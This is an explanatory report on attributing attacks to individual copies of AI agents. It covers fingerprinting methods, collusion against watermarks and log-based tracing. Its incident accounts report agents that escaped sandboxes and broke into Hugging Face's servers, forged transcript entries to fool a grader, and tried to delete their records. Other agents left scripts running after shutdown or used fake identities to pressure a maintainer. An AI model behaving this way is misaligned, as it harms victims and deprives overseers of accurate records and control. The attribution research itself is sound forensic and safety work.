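The fingerprint still helps. If investigators had started with 15 equally likely models, the tenant's share would have been only about 1.3% before the fingerprint was applied. But the fingerprint multiplies the probability of each of the 1,000 copies by 13.5, so it can't change their order. Even a perfect fingerprint would only restore the earlier figures of 20% for the tenant and 0.1% for each copy.

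The probability that a model carried out an attack depends on its share of all attacks as well as on the test result, so a test that is right 90% of the time doesn't always justify a 90% probability. Suppose a model carries out 1% of attacks, the test recognises it 90% of the time, and the test's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong models. With 15 candidates, the test would mistake each of the other models for this one about 0.7% of the time. A positive result would then mean a probability of about 56% that this model was the attacker, and 11% that the attack came from the tenant.

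### What could break the tie

Investigators can tell apart two copies with the same weights only if the copies differ in a way that leaves an observable trace. The main candidates are differences in harness, instructions, memory and hardware.

Harness differences are probably the easiest to see from the target, since a trap can detect how long a harness waits and what it hides. A trap could also distinguish two versions of one harness if an update changed one of those settings, although Pasquini and colleagues didn't test that. Suppose investigators are certain which model was used, and the tenant runs all 200 of its copies in one harness that only 100 of the other 800 copies use. If a trap identifies that harness, and the trap is right 92% of the time with its errors spread evenly over three alternatives, the probability that the attack came from the tenant rises from 20% to about 62%. But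 the probability that it came from any particular one of the tenant's copies is still only about 0.3%, because they all use the same harness.

A model's instructions also leave traces in its answers. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes software to help companies detect whether someone has stolen a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. The software converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then measures whether a suspect's answers are closer to those produced with the original prompt than to those produced with an unrelated one.

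On average, the choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in answers, but this ranged from 1.7% for general-knowledge questions to 42.9% for maths problems. When the suspect used the same model, a paraphrased copy of the prompt scored higher than an unrelated prompt in about 88% of comparisons. But on one task with short answers, adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone reduced this to little better than guessing.

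The bank couldn't easily use this method. It requires asking the suspect at least 25 chosen questions, and having one set of answers from the original prompt and another from an unrelated prompt in the same field. Chen and colleagues also tested only single answers, whereas an attacking agent takes many steps.

There is some evidence that a target can see the effects of an agent's prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the model behind a shopping agent, and its F1 score fell from 0.917 to 0.443 when they changed the prompt to give the agents a fixed browsing procedure. The new instructions clearly changed what the website could see, but they didn't test whether a website could work out which prompt an agent had. Even a reliable test for prompts couldn't tell the tenant's 200 copies apart if they all used the same one.

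Memory is more likely to differ between lines of instances, but it is visible at the target only when an agent acts on something it remembers. Pasquini and colleagues recorded a small example in which a Kimi-K3 agent wrote several texts to get the keys for one substation, then sent some of them again for another substation with the name changed. An agent that kept such texts in its notes might reuse them months later against a different victim. As with matching scripts, investigators would first have to check how often separate copies produce the same wording independently.

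Someone who could watch the tenant's network connections might learn more. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports that an observer who couldn't read the encrypted messages between users and cloud-based models could still recognise the model service from its traffic patterns. With the model fixed, a classifier could also sort prompts into six categories with about 65% accuracy, partly because their lengths differed. But an observer needs access to the link between the harness and the model, which the bank doesn't have. If the tenant runs both on one machine, that traffic may never cross a network.

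### Hardware traces in a model's output

Two copies with identical weights can write slightly different text if they run on different chips. Computers round the results of calculations, so the order in which a chip adds a long list of numbers affects the total. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, give an example of a calculation whose exact answer is 1. Nvidia's A100 graphics processor (GPU) gives about 0.99999994, while the H100 gives about 0.99999905.

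A model performs a huge number of these calculations, and the errors occasionally change which word it produces. When Wimbauer and colleagues asked the same model whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, it gave "yes" a probability of 38% on one system and 56% on another. The two systems had different software as well as different chips, so the chips alone may not account for the gap.

Wimbauer and colleagues used such differences to identify the software and GPU running a model from its text alone. They chose prompts that are sensitive to small errors, such as close yes-or-no questions and requests to repeat a rare string of characters. They trained classifiers on answers from 30 combinations of software and GPU, covering three types of GPU. With the model's randomness turned off, the classifiers identified the GPU type and the software every time, using only 113 prompts for one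 model.

Randomness in a model's choices, which the temperature setting controls, hides much of this signal. At temperatures of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, average accuracy in identifying the GPU type was 78%, 59% and 58%, compared with 33% for guessing. These figures apply only when the investigator trained the classifier at the temperature the target uses. When the temperatures differed, accuracy was between 34% and 42%.

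To use the method, the investigator must also know the model and its system prompt, be able to send it chosen prompts and read the replies, and have similar systems to compare it with. An earlier method, from Zhang and Foerster's *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024), distinguished GPU types with 84% to 100% accuracy when the investigator had full access to the model. According to Wimbauer and colleagues, this earlier method relies on the probabilities that the model assigns to words, which most chat services don't reveal.

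A bank under attack has none of this access. A trap may collect a few pieces of writing, but the bank doesn't know the agent's instructions, memory or temperature, and any of these could change the wording far more than a rounding error. Investigators might have less trouble getting comparison systems if the tenant runs an openly available model on common software, since they could rent the same types of GPU and build their own.

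Timing is easier to observe at the target, but nobody seems to have tested whether it reveals the hardware behind an attack. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that their browsing fingerprints mostly survived a change in the software that runs the model, but they didn't vary the GPU type or server location.

Wimbauer and colleagues' classifiers identify only the type of GPU a copy ran on, not the individual chip. Even if investigators could identify the type, all of the tenant's copies might run on it.

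Chips of the same type differ slightly. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, wanted to check that exported chips stay where their owners say they are. They wrote a program in which different parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter. Tiny manufacturing differences affect which part gets there first, so the order serves as a fingerprint. Among 24 Nvidia H200s, one run of about three seconds identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better match from two runs was always right. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) reports that memory delays also distinguish two chips of the same type every time.

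Both tests require special code to run on the chip itself, and Tee and Happel's also requires an earlier measurement for comparison. The bank's logs would contain neither fingerprint. The tests might be useful if the host state let investigators examine the tenant's machines, or if the company that rents them out agreed to help. Investigators could then confirm that they had found a particular chip, but they would still need records of which copy was running on it during the attack.

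## Separating copies that have been fine-tuned

Identical copies leave identical evidence until someone fine-tunes one of them. A model's weights determine the probability of each word it writes, and fine-tuning shifts those probabilities. A copy that the tenant trained on records of successful break-ins might try stolen passwords sooner than the other copies, or word its notes differently. With enough output to compare, investigators could in principle measure the difference.

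Identifying the variant behind an attack helps more when fewer copies share its weights. Suppose the tenant runs 200 copies, 50 of each of four variants. If investigators establish that the attack came from the tenant and from one particular variant, the chance that any given copy of that variant was the source rises from 0.5% to 2%. They still need other evidence to choose among the 50.

Most published tests of fine-tuned models check whether a variant descends from a particular base model. Developers care about this because a company could fine-tune somebody else's model and sell it as its own. The bank's investigators instead need to tell apart several variants of one base model, which depends on detecting what fine-tuning changed. Tests of descent rely on what fine-tuning leaves unchanged, so their success is little evidence that investigators can distinguish the variants.

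### Tests of descent

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that requires only sending prompts to the suspect model. The test sends the same random prompts to the suspect and to a possible parent, and counts how often both produce the same next token (a word or piece of a word). Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the test repeats the count between the suspect and a set of control models. It reports descent only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any control, after a correction for the number of comparisons.

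Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents that the test named were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true parent–child pairs. Adding prompts uncovered more true pairs but also more false ones, because the test began to pick up similarities unrelated to descent. The results also depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four picked at random, the share of correct answers fell to 55% on one collection of models and below 10% on another that included many specialised models. They also assume that whoever made the variant isn't trying to defeat the test, but a tenant might well try to.

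A variant can have several ancestors if someone fine-tunes a model that was itself a variant. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a procedure that returns a set of likely ancestors. The procedure checks whether any candidate is unusually close to the suspect, adds the closest one to the set, and repeats until no remaining candidate is unusually close. In one test with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both ancestors 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average. But the other 48 candidates were unrelated models picked at random. For variants with one ancestor or none, longer lists of candidates made the results somewhat worse, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to distractors such as models from the same family.

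Models from the same family are harder to tell apart than models from different families. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) makes small changes to multiple-choice questions and measures how a model's probabilities for the four answers change. For all 22 variants tested, the true parent ranked first among up to 19 candidates. True parent–child pairs scored higher than pairs from different families 100% of the time, and higher than other pairs from the same family 90% of the time.

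*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares models by the 20 tokens that each ranks highest after each of 250 prompts. The paper tests this method on five models that DeepSeek made by training existing models to imitate its R1 model. The true base was the most similar model for only one of the five and the second most similar for the other four. In two of those four cases, the most similar model was another variant of the same base.

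### Why a lasting fingerprint can't separate siblings

To prove that one model descends from another, a developer needs a fingerprint that survives fine-tuning. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) describes one computed from statistics of the model's weights. Two models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B in different ways, OpenR1-Qwen-7B and OpenThinker3-7B, kept the fingerprint of their base. This is useful for testing descent, but if both variants match the base, they also match each other, and the fingerprint can't separate them because the likelihood ratio between them is 1.

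The same is true of fingerprints that form even earlier. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that the random numbers a model starts from leave a pattern that persists through training. All 1,000 copies of the bank attacker's model, including any fine-tuned ones, share the same starting numbers. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) traced all 76 derivatives to the correct base family out of six, which still leaves an investigator with about a dozen suspects per family.

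Most of these tests also require querying the suspect model or accessing its weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) includes a version that works from text alone, which is closer to what the bank has. Examples from late in training leave a stronger trace in a model than early ones, so text from the model or its descendants should correlate with the order of its training data. The investigator needs to know that order, and every variant of the base model inherits the same trace.

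Any feature that separates variants of the same model must have changed during fine-tuning, so it may change again the next time someone trains the variant. If a line of instances keeps training on its own experience, a profile based on its writing in March may no longer match its writing in June.

### Telling two variants apart

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, come closest to testing siblings. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on maths problems with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. They made seven variants from each round of training by applying between 5% and 100% of the correction. They then tested whether a classifier could tell which of two models had written a single answer to an ordinary prompt, where guessing would be right half the time.

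On average, it distinguished variants from their base in about 59% of answers for Llama and 69% for Qwen. For neighbouring variants in the series, the figures were only about 52% and 56%.

Weak evidence from single answers can add up. If a classifier is right with probability p, each correct verdict multiplies the odds in favour of the true variant by p/(1 − p), and each wrong one divides them by the same amount. With independent answers, the average gain per answer in the logarithm of the odds is

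(2p − 1) × ln(p/(1 − p))

Starting from even odds, reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 10 answers at 69% accuracy, about 46 at 59%, and more than 900 at 52%. A trap that requires three short texts for every key might collect 10 answers from a persistent attacker, but not 900.

Variants that the tenant trained separately on different data might be easier to tell apart than two strengths of the same correction. Modarres and colleagues also compared successive releases of the same model, and the classifier correctly attributed 94% of answers from two versions of Mistral Small but only 67% from two versions of DeepSeek V4. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained from scratch on identical data wrote distinguishable text even when they differed only in their starting weights or in the order of the data, although the effect of order shrank as training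 went on.

Real attacks are probably less informative than these prompts. When Modarres and colleagues had a classifier choose between eight models from different families, it was right for 85–95% of explanations, advice and creative writing, but for only 36% of rewritten texts and 39% of summaries. Rewriting and summarizing leave a model less freedom, and a command to list a server's files leaves even less. The classifier was also trained on hundreds of answers from each candidate. The bank has no such samples from the tenant's variants, and may not know how many variants there are.

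### Marks inserted on purpose

A developer that gives copies of a model to several companies can put a different set of marks in each copy instead of relying on natural differences. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues use secret queries paired with unusual replies as the marks. The developer fine-tunes each copy on its own set of pairs and can later identify the copy by sending it the queries.

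The reply that marks a copy has to be unusual enough that other models won't give it, but training a model to give random replies to normal questions makes it worse at everything else. To choose a reply, Nasery and colleagues rank the possible next tokens by probability, skip the top ones that together account for 80%, and pick at random from the next three. During training, they repeatedly average the weights with the original ones and mix in ordinary text from the original model. This let them add 24,576 marks to Llama-3.1-8B with little loss in its test scores, compared with a few hundred at most for earlier methods. In a test with 8,192 marks, more than 60% still worked after further training on general instructions.

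Losing some marks isn't a serious problem. An unmarked model has at most a one in three chance of giving any particular secret reply, since the developer chose it at random from three. If the developer tries M queries and requires at least m matches, the chance of a false match is at most

exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/3)²)

With 60 matches out of 100, this is less than one in a million.

A mark can be very strong evidence, but it identifies only the copy that the developer issued. If the tenant obtained one marked copy and duplicated it 200 times, all 200 duplicates have the same marks. Investigators might learn which company lost the weights, but not which duplicate attacked the bank. Even the source of the leak can be uncertain. *ZK-Trace* (2026), a scheme for models that monitor interference with satellite navigation, can't distinguish a leak by the recipient from a leak by the issuer, because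 the issuer's server also holds every copy.

A mark doesn't help if the thief took the weights before the developer added it. The bank also can't query its attacker directly. It could hide a secret query in a honeypot and watch for the reply, but Nasery and colleagues designed their marks for models that companies offer to the public. An agent in the middle of a break-in might read the query as part of a long file and never reply.

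### When holders compare their copies

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) uses leaked films as an example to explain collusion. A distributor sends each reviewer a slightly different version of a film so that it can trace a leak to one person. But reviewers who compare their versions can combine scenes from each and leak a mixture that matches none of them.

If each mark is in only one copy, people who hold three copies can hide the marks by sending every incoming query to all three. A secret query meant to reveal one copy's mark will produce one odd reply and two normal ones, so they can give the majority answer or refuse to reply whenever the copies disagree.

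Nasery and colleagues respond by putting each mark in a random subset of the copies. Some marks will then be in all three of the colluders' copies, so all three will give the secret reply. The developer tries every query, gives each issued copy a point whenever the query for one of its marks gets the secret reply, and accuses the copy with the most points. In simulations with 2,048 issued copies and three colluders, this almost always found one of the three once there were more than 2,048 marks in all, or about 500 per copy. It can't guarantee finding the others, because colluders can always use just one of their copies unaltered.

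The proof by Nasery and colleagues requires a number of marks that grows with the number of colluders K in proportion to 2^K × K^(K+1). That factor is 648 for three colluders and 500,000 for five. Nasery and colleagues expect colluding groups to stay small, since running K copies for every query costs K times as much. This argument is weaker for a tenant that already runs 200 copies, if it obtained them from several sources.

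Other schemes have similar drawbacks. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) describes a scheme in which every pair of copies shares at least two marks. This requires at least N(N − 1) marks for N copies, or 39,800 for 200 copies. Colluders can also average the weights of their copies. For models that generate images, *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the averaged model doesn't reliably match any of the colluders' marks under existing methods. *BlackCATT* (2026) also found ordinary marks inadequate against averaging when several parties train a model together.

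### A theorem about what outputs can reveal

Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2026) argue in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* that the problem is not limited to any particular test. Their summary describes attribution to a specific model in realistic settings as "provably impossible, even with unlimited data".

One approach treats each model as a formal language, meaning a set of strings of symbols, which here is the set of all texts the model could produce. An investigator sees an endless stream of texts from one model and names a suspect after each one. The texts can come in any order, as long as every text the model could produce appears at least once. A collection of models is identifiable in the limit if some method always eventually names the right model and never changes its answer afterward. The computer scientist E. Mark Gold introduced this definition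 in 1967.

One of the paper's examples uses texts made only of the letter x. Model 1 can write a single x, model 2 can write up to two in a row, model 3 up to three, and so on, while one further model has no limit. If the longest text so far has 50 letters, it could have come from model 50 or from the unlimited model, and the investigator has the same problem at every later point. (Without the unlimited model, the problem disappears. The investigator names the model whose limit equals the longest text so far, and will eventually be right, so an infinite list of suspects isn't always fatal.)

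Cebrian and colleagues distinguish four cases:

| Number of candidate models | What defines a model | Identifiable in the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | The set of texts it can produce | Not in general |
| Infinite | The probability of each text | Not in general |
| Finite | The set of texts it can produce | Yes |
| Finite | The probability of each text | Not always |

The third case works because, for any two different sets, some text belongs to one and not the other. The fourth case is the paper's new result. Its proof uses only two models, which can both write any number of x's but with different probabilities. Because the stream may come in any order, an adversary can present the texts from shortest to longest, and the investigator then sees the same stream whichever model is responsible.

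### How far the theorem reaches

The proof depends on the adversary controlling the order. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that an investigator who saw random outputs could detect the difference in frequencies over time. For their two models, this wouldn't take many outputs. By their formulas, the first model writes an even number of x's half the time, and the second does so one time in six. If 10 of 20 random texts have an even number of x's, that result is about 357 times as likely under the first model as under the second.

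Practical classifiers use this kind of information. Nearly any language model could produce nearly any text with the right prompt, so the set of possible texts hardly distinguishes one model from another, but models differ in how likely they are to produce each text. Modarres and colleagues used these differences to identify which of eight models had written an answer, and were right for 81% of ordinary answers. A method that is usually right is consistent with the theorem, which only rules out methods that work for every possible stream of evidence.

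The worst case could happen in practice, though. An attacker chooses which messages to send, so it could generate 20 versions of each and send the one least typical of its model. Investigators also get only a limited sample. For copies with the same weights, even an unlimited random sample wouldn't help investigators tell them apart unless they knew of a difference in context.

Cebrian and colleagues also estimate how many variants an investigator might have to consider. They take a public catalogue with 359 language models and 112 datasets, and count each openly available model once on its own and once for each dataset that somebody could fine-tune it on. Adding the closed models gives more than 30,000 variants by 2025, and the number doubles about every six months. If each variant can use up to three datasets, the total approaches 10 million.

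Most of these 10 million combinations probably don't exist as models, so it would be a mistake to treat them all as suspects. The count is also too low in one respect, because training twice on the same dataset can produce different weights. With so many possibilities, the investigators' list may well omit the right variant, but if they had access to that variant, a test of descent could still identify its family.

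Computing power is less of an obstacle than the paper suggests. Cebrian and colleagues calculate that the Frontier supercomputer would need about 200 years to check everything that Americans generate with AI in a year against every known model. But the bank has only one attack to explain, and by their figures, Frontier at its peak speed could check a single text of 100,000 tokens against all known models in about 1.3 seconds. By the same arithmetic, checking it against 10 million variants would take roughly ten hours. Running a model takes several times more computation than they assume, so these estimates are too low. Even so, investigators would find it much harder to obtain the weights of the tenant's variants than to run them.

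## Tracing an action to one run through records

The 50 copies of one variant have the same weights but different histories. If someone kept a log of what each run did, investigators can search it for the run that sent a particular command.

The best evidence on how well records can tie an action to one run comes from July 2026, when agents operated by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) obtained nearly complete records of the runs involved and measured how often they could trace an action to one run. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Tracing these actions was much easier than tracing a tenant's would be, because OpenAI ran the agents, kept logs and gave the investigators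 access.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI resumed a set of tests called ExploitGym, which measure how well a model can exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet and from other agents. Each agent had to break into a target program using one specified flaw. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into using the specified flaw.

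Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed that all the sandboxes fetched software from the same package server, and that agents could leave each other messages in its folder names. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how OpenAI scored the tests.

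On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems over the next three days to run commands on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were runs of one internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The case is a fairly good stand-in for a tenant because more than 1,000 runs of the same model were active on the board. An investigator who knew only that the research model had posted a message would have had 1,074 candidates, each with about a 0.09% chance of having posted it.

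The agent that found the credentials gave them to all the others, so they are weaker evidence than usual for telling attackers apart. The agents also shared their routes into Hugging Face. One route used a script on the compromised servers that checked a public dataset every five seconds for new commands and uploaded the results there. Hugging Face's logs could therefore contain the same password and relay for attacks by different runs.

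### Matching messages to runs

Wijk and colleagues worked from a copy of the message board, which held about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and from about 1,300 transcripts. A transcript is the log of a single run, with the model's reasoning, the commands it issued and the results it got back. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long.

To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators randomly picked 100 messages sent between 7 and 13 July, excluding files. They had an AI agent search the transcripts for the command that posted each one. The agent found both the run and the command for 93 messages, only the run for six, and neither for one.

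Such a match is much stronger evidence than a similar technique or writing style. Most of the messages were long, odd strings full of names, times and technical details, and the command that posted a message contains the same string. If another run had read or quoted the message, its transcript would show the text arriving from the board first. A search of the records could therefore raise a candidate's probability from 0.09% to near certainty, even though almost all the candidates had the same weights.

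Wijk and colleagues conclude that the runs in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. The first figure is slightly optimistic if it rests on the sample alone, since matching 99 of 100 sampled messages to their authors is compatible with a true share of about 95%. The sample was drawn from messages on a server inside OpenAI, not commands on Hugging Face's machines. There seems to be no comparable figure for the commands, and it would probably be lower because of the shared relays.

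The names agents used on the board were a less reliable guide than the transcripts. Many agents named themselves after their task, so runs with the same task had similar names. The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours later, a second run with the same task arrived and took the name PHASEONE with a different ending. It received the first run's notes and went on to coordinate hundreds of agents. Wijk and colleagues at first thought PHASEONE was a stage in a larger project.

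They were initially unsure whether a name on the board always belonged to the same run. They needed nearly all the transcripts before they could trace virtually any message and conclude that a name usually did belong to one run. But on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another. At least 19 agents then published cryptographic keys and began signing messages, which might also give a copy an alibi.

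### An incomplete set of suspects

The investigators' first sets of records were much worse. OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, roughly 285 in total. It had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or of the flaws the agents exploited.

This method missed most of the attackers. On their second visit, Wijk and colleagues tried to trace 100 random messages. Of the 15 that concerned the attack, they matched only three to the runs that wrote them. OpenAI searched for the same 15 in more detail and matched six. It then sampled 2,000 messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those 300 to the 285 transcripts. OpenAI estimated the real share at roughly 30% because the search had missed some true matches.

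For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and collected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained both the board's address and the two letters that agents put at the start of their messages. This gave 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the earlier set. Searching for the board where the agents met worked far better than searching for suspicious behaviour.

If investigators had used the earlier set to name the author of a message about the attack, the right run would have been absent about 70% of the time. An investigator under pressure to name the closest match would then have blamed the wrong run. The random-message test helps guard against this error and would work in other cases too. Investigators need a list of actions from a source other than the suspects' own logs, so they can count how many have an author among the suspects. They should search more than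 once, because the first search on those 15 messages found only half of the matches that OpenAI found.

### Gaps in the transcripts

Even the fuller set of records was incomplete. The agents' containers, the software environments in which they ran commands, sometimes reset to an earlier state. A reset erased recent entries from the transcript and from the agent's memory, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. Two of the messages that investigators could trace only to a run came from one agent whose record was partly erased this way. In its reasoning, the agent remarked on seeing messages it didn't remember sending. If investigators had questioned it, it could have honestly denied writing them.

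Wijk and colleagues used a separate method to estimate that resets erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board. Some transcripts also end too early, and the investigators couldn't always establish why.

Other messages appeared after their author's transcript had ended, half an hour later in one case, two hours later in another and about three and a half hours later in a third. In the third case, the agent had started a background program that posted a message whenever anything on its machine ran a common archiving tool. The agent may still have been running, with the end of its transcript missing, or the program may have kept running after the agent stopped. Some agents deliberately left scripts that would report on the scoring process after the agents had submitted their answers and shut down.

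An action at 14:05 doesn't prove that the responsible run was active then, because the run could have left behind a script that acted after it stopped. The bank's investigators might wrongly rule out a copy because it had stopped by 14:05. They would need to find out what started the script as well as when it acted.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't feasibly reconstruct the missing times in the time available. So the investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times of the actions between those moments. They tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from the known times around it. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes of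 the true time.

This test makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster. Where they were sparse, the estimates could be off by hours, and the worst was off by about nine. Such estimates would usually put the theft of the hospital's password and its use at the bank five minutes later in the right order, but investigators would have to check how far each event was from a known time before relying on that order.

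### AI analysts and false entries

Three investigators couldn't read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they delegated most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while drafting a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

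GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and copies of it also helped investigate. Wijk and colleagues found that the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and in one case didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies but aren't confident that they would have caught them. This may not matter much for tracing individual messages, since a person can check a proposed match by comparing two strings. It matters more for a claim that something didn't happen, such as that no agent deleted its records, because checking it means repeating the whole search.

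Some entries in the transcripts were false. Many agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task properly. They worked out ways to make a transcript show a command the machine hadn't run, or a result the command hadn't produced. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain such entries. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some cases the investigators already knew about.

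All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents also had to take preparatory steps that are visible in the transcripts. Many agents wanted to delete earlier entries, but the investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July. They can't rule it out, partly because a successful deletion might leave no evidence.

The message board has a similar weakness. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained enough access to OpenAI's systems to edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues think such tampering is unlikely to have changed the record much, since the agents had little reason to do it. A tenant's copies would have a much stronger reason to alter the record of an attack on a bank.

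Two records kept by different parties are better evidence than one long record. An agent that falsifies its transcript also has to alter the board and the logs of the server it attacked to match. When the transcript and the victim's logs show the same command at the same moment, investigators have good reason to believe both.

### The victim's half and the vendor's half

For about a week after the attack, nobody had both halves of the evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company had recorded more than 17,000 events. Its staff used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline from these records, and worked out which credentials the attacker had touched. They could tell that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, working from many short-lived sandboxes, and they thought its harness resembled one for security research. But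 they didn't know which model it ran on, or whether a vendor hosted the model or the attacker ran it independently.

OpenAI had the transcripts but hadn't connected them with any victim. On 17 July, after learning of the disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected its own data. OpenAI's technical report also describes earlier warnings that the company had missed. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning in the research environment. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym test that was using the package server as a message board, and decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July they found that someone had gained administrator access to that server. They took it offline and fixed several flaws, but the incident response leaders didn't grasp the significance of the messages between agents. The tests resumed two days later on a fresh server,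 and the agents built a new message board.

A further alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to investigate. It found that agents had been storing stolen material in an account on an outside service, which the report calls Organization 1. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI called Hugging Face on 20 July to have them replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account in its own investigation.

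These three matches are not equally strong evidence. A stolen credential in both companies' files might have been a coincidence if it was one of those exposed on the public internet, where anyone could have found it. The account is better evidence, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use the same one for storage. The server name points directly to OpenAI, but it's unclear whether anyone at Hugging Face had recognised it before the call.

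OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July, in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. By then, Hugging Face had stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. Its own logs gave it enough information to close the flaws and replace its passwords, but only OpenAI could identify the runs and shut them down.

### 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

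Tracing was simpler in a second incident later that month. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran agents on two hacking exercises from 25 to 28 July and deliberately gave them internet access. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Incident Report*, some of the agents targeted real people and organisations.

AISI reports that it made 122 runs, found 19 unauthorised actions and assigned them to 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the exercises involved seven models. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

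In the most serious case, described in Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created several fake online identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The identities could have looked to the maintainer like several people who agreed, but AISI could tell that a single agent was behind them. Records of runs can thus correct the mistake of treating one agent as several, which the victim has no way of noticing.

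AISI had the advantage of having started every run itself. There were also only 122 runs, and nothing in its account suggests that the agents pooled their work as OpenAI's did. If AISI had known only that one of its agents was responsible for an action, each run would have had a 0.8% chance of being the source. Once it had the logs, the remaining question was whether they were complete, and nobody has published a test of log completeness like the one with 100 messages. The maintainer would have had no way to trace a fake identity to AISI.

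### Sending a signal into the vendor's logs

Hugging Face and OpenAI found their connection partly by luck, through a phone call about passwords. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a deliberate way to make such a connection. The victim can't see the vendor's logs but can influence what goes into them, because whatever an agent reads usually ends up in a call to its model. A canary is a distinctive signal that someone places where an agent will read it.

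The procedure has four steps:

1. An authorised investigator, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, draws up a list of possible canaries that suit the situation. It secretly picks a few at random and puts them in material that the agent is likely to read.
2. The investigator notes when the agent reads the material. It sends the chosen canaries to each vendor that might be hosting the model, with a narrow time window around that moment.
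3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in the window and counts how many of the chosen canaries each one contains.
4. The vendor ranks the sessions that contain enough of them. It can then warn or suspend the account behind a match, or give the results to the investigator.

The simplest canary is a unique string, such as a made-up reference number or file name. In experiments without filtering, Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference number they put in a conversation and every random code they put in a website's response. An exact match on a long random code is nearly conclusive, but the agent's operator can prevent a match by using software that rewrites everything before the model sees it.

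Against such operators, Chocron and colleagues use properties of the material as canaries. On a website these might include the purpose of a page, its layout or its style of writing. Each property is common, so the vendor looks for a combination. If the investigator plants k properties, and F is the set of properties that the vendor's software detects in a session, the session matches when

|F ∩ K| ≥ m

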